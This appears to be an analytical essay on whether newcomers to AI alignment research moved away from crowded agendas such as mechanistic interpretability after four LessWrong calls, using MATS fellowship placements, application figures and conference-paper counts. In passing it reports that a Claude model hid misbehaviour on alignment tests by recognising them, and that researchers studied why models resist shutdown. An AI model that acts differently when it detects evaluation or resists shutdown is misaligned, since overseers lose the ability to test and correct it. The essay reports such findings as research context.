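# Measuring whether newcomers heeded calls to leave crowded alignment agendas

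## The calls and what heeding them would mean

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than people. It divides into agendas, which are lines of research with shared problems and methods. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it learned in training and the numbers it computes while producing an answer. AI control looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed agents are and how to align them. There are many other agendas, and *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which sorts them into four groups, warns that its categories overlap substantially.

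A newcomer is someone choosing a first sustained research direction. A common route is from a university club to a bootcamp such as ML4Good or ARENA, sometimes with a weekend hackathon on the way, and then to a fellowship such as MATS. Other people start at AI Safety Camp or on a short grant. Fellowship places usually belong to a stream, which is one mentor or a small group of mentors and their agenda. Choosing a stream often means choosing an agenda, so a newcomer's direction depends on which mentors have room as well as on what the newcomer thinks is important.

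Mechanistic interpretability is the agenda that people most often call crowded. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that it draws people because its puzzles are unusually attractive to technical people and its teaching material is better than that of newer areas such as AI control. Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds by 2025.

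An agenda is crowded if one more researcher would add less to it than to some other agenda. An agenda with hundreds of people may not be crowded if it has work for thousands. Nanda told Wiblin that he wanted more talented people in interpretability, as in every other part of AI safety. He also thought that people overrate how easily researchers can switch subfields, and that he would be much less effective in another one himself. So he limited his advice to newcomers with no strong preference, who he thought should probably go to a more neglected subfield.

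A redirection call is a public text in which someone asks researchers to move away from one agenda, towards another, or both. The main cases are four texts published on the web forum LessWrong between August 2023 and June 2026. They differ a good deal in what a reader would have to do to follow them.

### Four texts

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie was teaching newcomers when he wrote the earliest of these calls, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He went through a published list of twenty reasons for thinking that interpretability reduces risk and rejected most of them, generally because other methods usually do the same job better. If a lab announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he expected that it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. He objected most strongly to the plan of listing every feature inside a model and checking the list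 for dangerous ones. He argued that a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun, and that the dangerous properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking, which no single feature contains.

Segerie argued in the essay that too large a proportion of junior researchers did interpretability. He reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons had 3.12 times as many participants as other hackathons by the same organiser. He said he had steered too many students towards interpretability himself. He was less sure that the same was true of senior researchers. He recommended many alternatives, including technical work for AI governance, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, adversarial training, criticism of other agendas, newsletters and public outreach. He exempted people with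 a strong comparative advantage in interpretability and wanted a "non-zero" number to stay.

A fall in the share of newcomers who work on interpretability would count as heeding Segerie, though he did not say how far it should fall. It is harder to track where people went instead. Someone who took the advice and started making videos about AI risk would disappear from every research record and look like a dropout. Latent adversarial training, which stress-tests a model by disturbing its internal activations, is hard to classify because the essay presents it both as a possible end point for interpretability and as an alternative to it. Two careful people could therefore classify the same project differently.

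Sixteen months later, John Wentworth made a broader complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024). He argued that most of the field was "streetlighting", a term that comes from the story of a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He illustrated this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that would expose a lie. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on something easier, has results to show, and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, most of the people who remain are like Bob, whether or not the easy problems matter. Wentworth added that many newcomers briefly see the hard problem, find no way to start on it, and return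 to easier work without noticing.

Wentworth addressed his advice to whoever builds the field, not to Bob, and told the researchers he was criticising that they were not his intended audience. He advised field-builders to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, instead of typical science undergraduates from effective altruism student clubs, and to give these recruits a community mostly separate from the existing one. Signs that field-builders heeded him would therefore be changes in who enters the field and where recruiters look, and new venues like the theory conference ILIAD, which he praised. An ordinary computer science student already in the pipeline can hardly follow this advice.

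A count of papers would also miss most newcomers who took up the hard problems. Under Wentworth's own model, most of them would do what Alice did, and she publishes nothing on eliciting latent knowledge before she leaves. The baseline is disputed too, since one later reviewer of the essay on LessWrong objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Without agreement on who was entering in 2024, there is no baseline for claiming that entrants have since become more advanced.

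The third text, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), came from within the crowded agenda. It reported that the DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and called on others to join its new approach. Under this approach, a researcher should start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a proxy task (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on that problem), and try the simplest methods first. The leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on alignment tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

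Nanda and colleagues addressed researchers in industry and academia who share their goal of making advanced AI go well. They asked for a change of method, largely from people who would keep using interpretability skills, and claimed that an additional interpretability researcher is more likely to have an impact this way. They did not ask anyone to stop reverse-engineering.

That makes the usual count of papers by topic a poor measure. The DeepMind team sorts work by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to explain the model's behaviour. They define mechanistic interpretability as work that does both, and now encourage interpretability researchers to take on anything that does either. Suppose a fellow who had planned to reverse-engineer a small circuit reads the essay and instead builds a deception detector from a large model's activations. The fellow has fully complied,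 but the count stays the same because both the planned project and the actual one are classed as interpretability. Suppose another fellow complies just as fully by abandoning internals and reading models' written reasoning to study why they resist shutdown, as the DeepMind team did. The count of interpretability projects then falls by one, as if the fellow had left the field.

A better measure would record whether each paper tests its method on a task that matters outside interpretability, and whether it compares the method with simple alternatives such as prompting. This measure has no obvious baseline. Nanda and colleagues themselves found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. They had the impression that most of the field preferred curiosity-driven basic science, which is a wider category.

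Labels alone can also create an apparent shift. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time equivalents and the DeepMind essay among its outputs. The review first appeared about two weeks after the essay, so very few of those people can have been newcomers who changed course after reading it. The figure is therefore more useful as a baseline than as evidence of a response.

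The last of the four calls is a borderline case. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) announced in *PSA* on 12 June that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later narrowed the title to "directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the original wording unnecessarily provocative. They say most of the AI safety community works less directly, on capability evaluations, risk assessment, control, policy and demonstrations. The exceptions they knew of were the Alignment Research Center (ARC, a small theoretical group), probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals.

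Nguyen and Barnett did not ask readers to do anything. In a note added to *PSA*, they said that they were neutral on whether the situation was good or bad and that neither of them works on alignment. Newcomers may respond anyway. Nanda complained to Wiblin that many people in AI safety get too caught up in neglectedness, and such a reader would treat "almost nobody works on this" almost as an instruction. If the notice caused applications to ARC to rise after June 2026, it would still be odd to say that the applicants had obeyed it.

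### Who counts as working on alignment

One commenter immediately disputed the count in *PSA*, estimating that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work, which the commenter called fewer than outsiders might think but far more than almost nobody. The two sides disagreed about which work counts, not about who works where. The commenter included research on supervising stronger models, on how training generalises, on mechanistic interpretability and on testing models for bad behaviour, because its lessons are likely to carry over to more powerful systems. Nguyen and Barnett counted only work that unarguably addresses the superintelligent case, and said they had no strong view on exactly where to draw the line.

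The line they draw is hard to apply consistently. Other commenters on *PSA* asked why it included debate, a technique in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can reward the better case. One objected that debate will not work at every level of capability and supplies only a training signal. The same commenter said that "alignment" covers two goals, finding methods that work for AI of any strength and finding methods good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The second goal may be much easier, and far more of the current work plausibly serves it.

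*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* made a similar complaint before the notice appeared, that few people work on alignment and barely any work on its core difficulty. It argued that labs align current models by training them on human feedback, but people will not be able to reliably rate the work of systems that surpass them.

The measured response depends on how alignment is defined. Suppose the narrow definition covers 30 people and the broad one 300, and 15 newcomers to the field join ARC. Alignment then grows by 50% under the narrow definition and 5% under the broad one. If the 15 instead move to ARC from mechanistic interpretability, the narrow count still grows by 50%, but the broad count stays the same because it already included them. Researchers have to fix the definition before they look at the data, because otherwise they could choose the result by choosing the definition.

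### From reading to being hired

Several steps separate an essay from a changed career, and most of the available records cover only the later ones. The delays below are rough estimates, each measured from the previous step.

| Step | Rough delay | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text or hearing its argument | Days to three months | Votes, comments, links |
| Changing one's mind | Days to three months | Usually nothing |
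| Applying | Up to six months, until the next intake | Choice of streams on an application |
| Starting a placement | Two to four months | Cohort lists |
| Publishing | Four to twelve months | Preprints, then conference papers |
| Being hired | Three to eighteen months | Staff pages, announcements |

When these delays are added up, a first paper should appear between six months and a little over two years after the essay, and a job should follow the essay by nine months to almost four years. Some people are hired before they publish. By early December 2026, Segerie's essay was more than three years old, so most of its effects had had time to reach the hiring stage. The DeepMind essay was just a year old, so a response could show up in applications and placements, but only in the quickest papers. Readers of the June notice had had time for perhaps one round of applications.

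It is also unclear when newcomers first encountered these arguments. Nanda summarised the DeepMind argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the posts went up, and he had given newcomers his advice about neglected subfields months earlier. People also hear arguments in conversation. In *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026), an interpretability researcher describes meeting Stephen Casper, a long-standing critic of the field, at Princeton's alignment club and being surprised at how convincing he was. Anyone persuaded that way might have read none of the four texts. Others may read a text and reject it, as yogesh rejected the DeepMind essay in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*.

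People drop out at each step. In a hypothetical year, 1,000 newcomers choose a direction, and 400 of them encounter the argument for leaving interpretability. If a tenth of those accept it, and half of the 40 persuaded find a place elsewhere, 20 people move. Persuading 40 people would be a real achievement for a blog post, but interpretability's share of the year's newcomers would fall by only two percentage points, which ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide.

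Placements may not show even this much, because mentors offer a limited number of places. If 100 people apply for eight places in an interpretability stream and only 60 apply the next year, the mentor still takes eight. Segerie noted in 2023 that interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, so a fall in interest would leave the number of fellows unchanged. Applications are closer to the decision the calls try to influence.

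### Counts, shares and the counterfactual

An agenda's count is the number of people or papers in it, and its share is that number as a fraction of the whole field. When the field grows, the count can rise while the share falls. For example, if interpretability grew from 160 of 400 researchers to 240 of 800 over a few years, its count would rise by half but its share would drop from 40% to 30%. Someone could then cite the count to argue that the calls failed, or the share to argue that they worked.

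The right measure depends on the call. Segerie objected to the proportion of junior researchers in interpretability, so the fair test of his call is interpretability's share of newcomers. "Almost nobody" in the 2026 notice refers to a count, and a neglected area could double its headcount while losing share in a field that tripled. For the DeepMind call, the right measure is the fraction of interpretability researchers' work that uses the pragmatic approach.

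Figures for the whole field can also mislead because they mix newcomers with incumbents, the people already established in an agenda. Suppose a field of 500 people has 200 in interpretability, and 100 newcomers join. At the old rate, 40 of them would choose interpretability. If only 20 do, the share among newcomers halves, but the field-wide share falls only from 40% to 36.7%, or 220 people out of 600. Now suppose instead that 40 newcomers choose interpretability as before, while 30 incumbents leave it for other agendas. The field-wide share falls further, to 35%, which would suggest a stronger response from newcomers even though none of them responded.

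The effect of a call is the difference between what happened to the agenda and what would have happened without the call (the counterfactual), and even clean data on newcomers show only what happened. Suppose that interpretability's share of newcomers was 50%, 45% and 40% in three successive years, that an essay then appeared, and that the share was 35% the next year. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the essay lowered the share by five points. But the share was already falling by five points a year, and if that would have continued anyway, the essay had no effect. The same comparison can also miss a real effect. If the earlier shares were 30%, 35% and 40%, and the share stayed at 40% the year after the essay, the essay would seem to have failed, although the trend pointed to 45% and the essay may have kept the share five points lower.

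Nobody can observe what would have happened without the calls, and extending a trend by one more year is only a guess at it. That guess is least reliable for the DeepMind essay, which announced a change its own team had already been making for a year.

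## Fellowship applications and placements

Fellowships record who applied to work on what and who got a place, and both bear on whether newcomers heeded a call. The most detailed public figures come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with established researchers in Berkeley or London for about three months. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

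### How a place comes about

At MATS, advisers help choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and a fellow's project follows from the mentor's agenda. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" in its account of how it picked mentors for winter 2024-25. In that round, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, for a cohort of 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more and took some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It then decided how many fellows each mentor could have.

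In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explained why the organisers start with mentors. They argued that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, and that MATS's funding depends partly on how much funders like the mentors. They also worried about steering the field by accident. MATS then had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so taking too many mentors with one style of research could change what the whole field worked on.

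Fellows have some freedom once they arrive. Rocket, Gil and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort and found that about a quarter of fellows had total control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were in between. Occasionally a fellow switched streams. But most of what decides a fellow's agenda happens before they arrive, and much of it before any newcomer applies.

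The winter 2024-25 figures give an idea of how much. "Agency" in the table covers agent foundations, cooperative AI and some related work.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

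Interpretability had the most would-be mentors and the lowest mentor acceptance rate, and ended up with 23% of the fellows. If MATS had accepted interpretability mentors at the average rate for all tracks, 44%, the track would have had ten or eleven mentors instead of seven. With the same number of fellows per mentor, it would have taken about 27 of the 77 places, or 35%. This difference of twelve percentage points comes from mentor selection alone, regardless of what newcomers wanted.

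A redirection call could also change placements by influencing MATS's advisers. Nanda advised MATS on mentors for this cohort and the next, and five of the twelve advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Still, an adviser who came to think interpretability was overcrowded could lower its share of places even if no newcomer changed their mind.

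### The cohorts on either side of August 2023

Segerie's essay urging newcomers to look beyond interpretability appeared in August 2023, as the summer MATS cohort was finishing its projects and a few months before the winter cohort started. The two cohorts therefore allow a rough before-and-after comparison. According to Rocket and colleagues, about a fifth of the summer cohort's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. In the winter cohort, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, which filled the first day of a two-day symposium. On these figures, interpretability's share more than doubled just after the essay appeared.

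However, the summer figure covers only mechanistic interpretability, while the winter figure covers all interpretability, including concept-based interpretability, which the organisers listed as a separate agenda. Rocket and colleagues also reported that mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the winter talks, which is more comparable to the summer figure of one fifth. Ryan Kidd, one of the co-authors, wrote in the comments that 44% of the winter fellows worked on interpretability. The three figures for the winter cohort therefore span 15 percentage points, which is larger than any plausible effect of a blog post.

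Even the rise from a fifth to 37% is a rough comparison. Some summer fellows' work did not appear at the symposium, and a project could fall into several categories. Nanda's winter fellows worked in pairs, so the share of talks may not equal the share of people. If the two shares are roughly equal, the rise amounts to about eleven people in a cohort of 63, and three or four mentors could account for all of them.

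The summer 2023 cohort provides a clean "before" group, because its mentors were in place and its fellows had chosen their streams, and mostly their projects, before Segerie's essay came out. SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, named 15 mentors when it opened applications, which closed on 7 May 2023. Only one of those names had changed by the time the cohort ran. The fellows started their research on 10 July.

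The winter cohort is a much less clean "after" group. MATS took applications from 20 October to 17 November 2023, so applicants had had two or three months to read the essay, but it is unclear when MATS chose most of the mentors. The list was not final when applications opened: three of the announced mentors, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans, are not among the 23 who eventually mentored, and four of the 23 were not in the announcement. *Agent foundations track in MATS* explains that Vanessa Kosoy's stream missed the original announcement because Kosoy joined at the last moment.

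Only six of the 15 summer mentors returned for the winter, so the comparison is largely between two different sets of mentors. The rise therefore does not show whether newcomers heeded Segerie, nor would a fall have.

Application numbers might have helped here, but the only published figures for these cohorts are totals, 461 for the summer and 429 for the winter, with no breakdown for the interpretability streams. Some winter fellows did discuss the question Segerie raised. Nanda's month of remote training, which began in late November, included a discussion group on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. The participants had applied to his stream before the training began, and he chose 10 of the 30 mainly on their performance in a two-week research sprint.

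The organisers' response is easier to see. Rocket and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented in the winter cohort, and planned to reduce its share of the next one in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. They said that would-be fellows and mentors were still strongly interested in it. A year later, 23% of fellows were in interpretability, compared with Kidd's figure of 44%. The two figures may use different categories, since the later one sorts fellows by their mentor's track, but the fall is consistent with the organisers' plan. Someone who saw only the placements might have concluded that newcomers had heeded the essay, but the organisers had said in advance that they would make the cut themselves. The organisers may have been persuaded by arguments like Segerie's, which would be an effect of the calls on field-builders rather than on newcomers.

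### What people applied for in summer 2026

Much better application data exist for summer 2026 in MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 and meant to help design the next selection round. Someone at MATS or working for it presumably produced the analyses, since they use internal records such as mentors' evaluations of their fellows.

The tables are more reliable than the commentary around them. A stated takeaway in MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* is that control streams weighted mathematical skill strongly negatively, but the coefficient in the table is slightly positive (+0.15). The commentary in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree as growing, but the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%. The counts do not always agree either. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants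 made it to each stage?* counts 804 people at the final stage, while MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059.

In that round, 2,203 people applied. They first chose the broad tracks that interested them, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. MATS then scored the rest and let those who scored higher apply to particular streams. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and 189 people were ranked for at least one stream. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The table covers the three main groups of empirical streams, and its per-stream figures come from simple division.

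| Group of streams | Streams | Distinct applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked by at least one stream | Ranked per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 5.1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 4.5 |

Interpretability had the most applicants per stream, which made it the hardest of the three groups to get into, although more people applied to each of the other two. The figures understate interest in interpretability because they exclude Nanda's stream, which selects separately and is probably one of the biggest attractions in the field. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. The figures also exclude three streams that withdrew, and they count one stream, Shard, in both the interpretability and control groups because its work spans the two.

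The 604 people who applied to interpretability streams had not necessarily chosen interpretability over other agendas, because MATS doesn't limit how many streams someone can apply to, and most applicants clearly applied to more than one. The three groups add up to 1,930, far more than the number of people at that stage. If 804 people reached it, only 200 had not applied to interpretability, so at least 499 of the 604 must also have applied to an evaluations stream. If the true total was 1,059, the minimum overlap is still 244. A newcomer who partly followed Segerie's advice, by adding control streams to an application that already included interpretability, would not reduce the interpretability count.

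A stream application takes effort, so it is better evidence of interest than a ticked box. One applicant to the winter 2026 round, yeedrag (2025), reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on the whole process, 13 of them on stream-specific applications to MATS. But stream applications also introduce a selection problem, because nearly two-thirds of the summer 2026 applicants, by the count of 804, did not get far enough to submit one, and their preferences are missing from the table.

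Applicants' first choices, broken down by agenda, would be better evidence of what newcomers wanted to do than any published figure, but MATS did not provide that breakdown. It did count how often preferences were met. Applicants at the final stage could rank their streams, and of the 108 who went on to accept an offer, 40 (37%) got their first choice, 26 got their second or third, and 24 got their fourth or lower. The other 18 were placed in a stream they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a ranking. So people often end up working on an agenda other than the one they most wanted.

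Labels are a problem in counts of fellows, as they are in counts of papers. MATS describes Nanda's stream in much the same terms as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote that essay, runs a stream that tests interpretability techniques against simpler baselines. Fellows in both streams still count as interpretability fellows.

ARC is one of the few exceptions that Nguyen and Barnett allowed, but its MATS stream looks for mathematically grounded, mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. A study could easily misclassify a newcomer who joined the stream after reading *PSA* as another recruit to mechanistic interpretability.

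Mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere also share one application for a "megastream", whose topics include control, oversight, model internals, model welfare and security. Fellows hear dozens of project pitches when they arrive, spend about a week trying some out, and then receive an assignment based on their preferences. Because these fellows choose an agenda after placement, their applications cannot show which one they chose, and a cohort list would show it only if it gave projects as well as streams.

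### How many applicants interpretability could lose

Interpretability had so many applicants in summer 2026 that a call could have persuaded many of them to go elsewhere without changing placements. Even if an essay had persuaded half of the 604 applicants, 302 would have remained for the eight streams, or about 38 per stream and more than seven for each of the 41 people whom mentors ranked. There were probably fewer than 41 places, since some of those ranked would have ended up on the waiting list. Mentors could therefore still have filled every place, leaving interpretability's share of the cohort unchanged.

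Mentors might have had to settle for weaker fellows. If the persuaded half were a random sample, about 20 of the 41 would have left with them, and mentors would have had to go further down their lists. Not all mentors would have been willing to do this; in summer 2023, one took nobody because no applicant met the required standard. The effect also depends on who leaves. Among applicants with complete scores, mathematical ability was the strongest predictor of being ranked by an interpretability stream, with a standardised coefficient of +1.16. If a call appealed mainly to the strongest mathematicians, it would affect the streams sooner than the headcount suggests. But the first sign would probably be a change in the quality of fellows, which placement counts don't measure.

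Interpretability streams had more than 1.5 times as many applicants as control streams, yet they ranked about five people each, while control streams ranked between four and five. Evaluations streams ranked slightly more than either. The number of people a stream takes seems to depend mostly on how many its mentors can supervise. This is what one would expect from a programme that allocates places to mentors in advance, though three groups alone are weak evidence.

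The same limit applies in the agendas that persuaded newcomers want to join. Control and oversight streams also had 48 applicants each for a handful of places. If 300 more people had applied, the streams would have rejected 300 more. Some of those who switched might have been poor candidates, since control mentors put more weight on software engineering and less on mathematics than interpretability mentors did. A newcomer persuaded by a call can apply to the favoured agenda, be rejected, and end up in an interpretability stream they ranked third. For placements to follow newcomers' preferences, mentors in the favoured agenda would need to offer more places.

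A drop from 76 applicants per stream to 38 would have been obvious from the previous cohort's figure, but MATS has published this breakdown for only one cohort. That cohort was also the first whose applications were reviewed centrally rather than by each stream, so any comparison with earlier rounds would have to allow for the new procedure.

### Baselines for the other calls

The summer 2026 data are more useful as a baseline for the calls about neglected theoretical work. Of the 2,203 applicants, 687 (31%) ticked the theory track. They did so before Nguyen and Barnett published *PSA* on 12 June, so none can have been responding to it. If *PSA* drew people towards the problems it described as abandoned, the theory share should be higher in later rounds.

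Ticking a track is a weak commitment. Applicants could tick as many as they liked, and they made 3,465 ticks across the five tracks, about one and a half each. At least 167 of those who ticked theory must also have ticked the much larger empirical track. The offer counts overlap in the same way, so some of the 36 offers that MATS lists for people who ticked theory may have been for empirical streams. A track is also much wider than an agenda, so an applicant who ticked theory was not necessarily choosing agent foundations.

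Wentworth wanted field-builders to recruit people with more technical training. MATS's figures on applicants' education give a rough baseline for this, though a doctorate is a crude measure of the training he meant. MATS reports that 20% of applicants for summer 2024 were at doctoral level, followed by 24% for winter 2024-25 and 27% and 28% for the next two cohorts. Wentworth published his essay in December 2024. If that winter's applications closed in the autumn, as they had the year before, the share rose from 20% to 24% before the essay and then more slowly after it, reaching 28% over two cohorts. The figure drops to 8% for summer 2026, but the drop may not be real, because the education categories for that cohort add up to only 75% of applicants, compared with 98% to 101% for the others.

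Raw applicant numbers are hard to use because the size of the pool changes so much. MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, then 878, 1,454, 1,296 and finally 2,210 for summer 2026. The total grew by 71% between the last two rounds, so an agenda could have lost a third of its share of applicants and still received more applications than before.

The track categories also change between cohorts. Interpretability was its own track in winter 2024-25, but by summer 2026 it was part of a single empirical track with evaluations and control. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, including one for founders and field-builders. A series of track choices across these cohorts would show breaks caused entirely by the renaming.

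### Other fellowships and former fellows

A newcomer who leaves interpretability may apply to a programme other than MATS. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, is a census of projects and mentor streams at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg had been applying to such programmes and reading their project lists. The census labels each project on the programmes' public lists with its research themes, to show where the field is "betting" on training its next researchers.

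The census therefore measures the supply of projects. Projects are on the public list because mentors proposed them, however many people apply. If an agenda's share of projects fell after a call, that would probably mean that mentors or organisers had moved. The census is still useful for studying newcomers because it counts the openings available to them. If the same labels were applied every year and combined with the number of applicants for each project, researchers could tell whether interest in an agenda had fallen or only the number of openings.

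For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled a data set from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships on technical safety, governance and journalism, including 218 from MATS. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship. Around 80% seemed to still work in AI safety, though Clay judged this quickly, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional.

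The analysis does not sort people by agenda, so by itself it cannot show whether they left interpretability. It does show that fellowship cohorts overlap. Thirteen people had links to both MATS and SPAR, and nine to both MATS and AI Safety Camp. Adding the cohorts together would count someone who did interpretability at both SPAR and MATS twice. Also, 15% of the MATS alumni had already done another of these fellowships, so they were not strictly newcomers, and for some of them the research direction they took at MATS was probably not their first.

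A better use of the data set would be to measure how many people who started in interpretability had left it two years later. A researcher could do this by looking up each person's stream and their later papers or job. The raw data contain personal information, so Clay grants access individually on request. The sample would still be skewed because it includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to do so.

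### What programmes would need to publish

Most of what is missing would fit on a single page per cohort. Fellowships would need to publish:

- The date on which they settled the mentor list, and the dates on which applications opened and closed. Without these nobody can tell which cohorts came before a call and which came after it.
- The number of people who applied to mentor in each agenda, the number accepted, the places they offered and the places left empty.
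- The number of distinct applicants to each agenda, how many of them applied to nothing else, and how many put it first. Streams that select separately, like Nanda's, should be included.
- The number of offers and acceptances in each agenda, and the number of applicants whom mentors would have been happy to take if they had had room.
- The topic and method of every project, sorted by one set of definitions for all cohorts. A project that belongs to two agendas should have both labels. Recording the method separately would show whether interpretability fellows had become more pragmatic.
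- Which applicants were applying for the first time, and which had already done another fellowship.

MATS could probably produce much of this now for the five cohorts since summer 2024, because the 2026 analyses already use application data from all of them. Such detailed figures could identify someone, since mentors in the smallest groups of streams ranked only four people. Merging small agendas before publication would mostly solve this privacy problem. Figures for 2023, the year of Segerie's essay, would be harder to produce because people applied to each stream separately.

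In summer 2026, applicants to MATS could name the streams that interested them on the first form, before any screening. MATS found that many later applied to streams they had not named, and some of those streams ranked them, so its analysis recommends making the question even more optional or dropping it for most people. That change is sensible for matching fellows with mentors, but it would make the record of applicants' interests worse. The first form is the only place where all 2,200 applicants could name a stream, including the majority who were screened out before they could apply to one.

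## Conference papers and preprints

Mentors' capacity limits how many fellows an agenda can take, but no similar limit applies to papers. Papers are also public and dated, so anyone can count them without a fellowship's cooperation. In 2026, two projects used language models to sort tens of thousands of conference papers by topic. Their estimates of how fast safety research has grown are close, but they differ on which topic led the field in the years before the first redirection call.

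### From papers to an agenda count

The count of an agenda's papers can change by a factor of ten depending on where one looks. Most machine-learning research appears at large annual conferences such as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and usually also as preprints on arXiv, a server that posts papers without peer review. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, returned 9 items for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field posted on LessWrong, counts 125 and 257 preprints for the same two years. The preprint search was somewhat wider because it also covered sparse autoencoders (which split a model's activity into simpler features) and probing (which trains a small classifier to read information from that activity).

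The next decision is which papers count as safety research. Keywords are easy to use but ambiguous. For example, "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* originally searched for the word "interpretability" on its own, which caught so much ordinary machine learning that dropping the term cut the count severalfold. A language model can take context into account, so both 2026 projects gave one the title and abstract of each paper, along with written definitions. The result then depends heavily on those definitions.

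Each safety paper also needs a topic, and the counts depend on how topics are defined. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences. In 2025, 3,720 papers had a keyword containing the phrase "language model", but only about 1,296 came under the topic "large language models". Anyone counting interpretability papers would likewise have to decide whether probing, sparse autoencoders and explainability are one topic or several.

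Researchers must then date the papers. A preprint's date is the day its authors posted it, while the conference may take place most of a year later. Finally, because the calls concern newcomers, researchers must work out which authors were new to the field, which neither of the 2026 projects did.

### Two counts of the same conferences

One of the two projects is an online tracker of the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model sorted the papers into safety, reliability, ethics and everything else. It classified 2,328 (4.2%) as safety papers and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest topic with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming with 286. Agent foundations had 27 papers and control had 9.

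The other project, Silva and Oduro's November 2026 preprint *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences to find out whether safety research addresses racism, and found that it almost never does. The conferences are the tracker's three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics. Silva and Oduro used one model to screen all the papers and a second to recheck the candidates and remove those in which safety was only a minor topic. That left 2,182 safety papers, of which 761 were on interpretability, 37 on agent foundations and 2 on control.

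| Year | Safety papers in the tracker | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers in Silva and Oduro | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The two projects started from almost the same papers at the three conferences they both cover. Both list 3,669 accepted papers for 2020, 4,998 for 2022 and 6,619 for 2023. The projects are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and their four classes have nearly identical names. Their agreement on the growth of safety research is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

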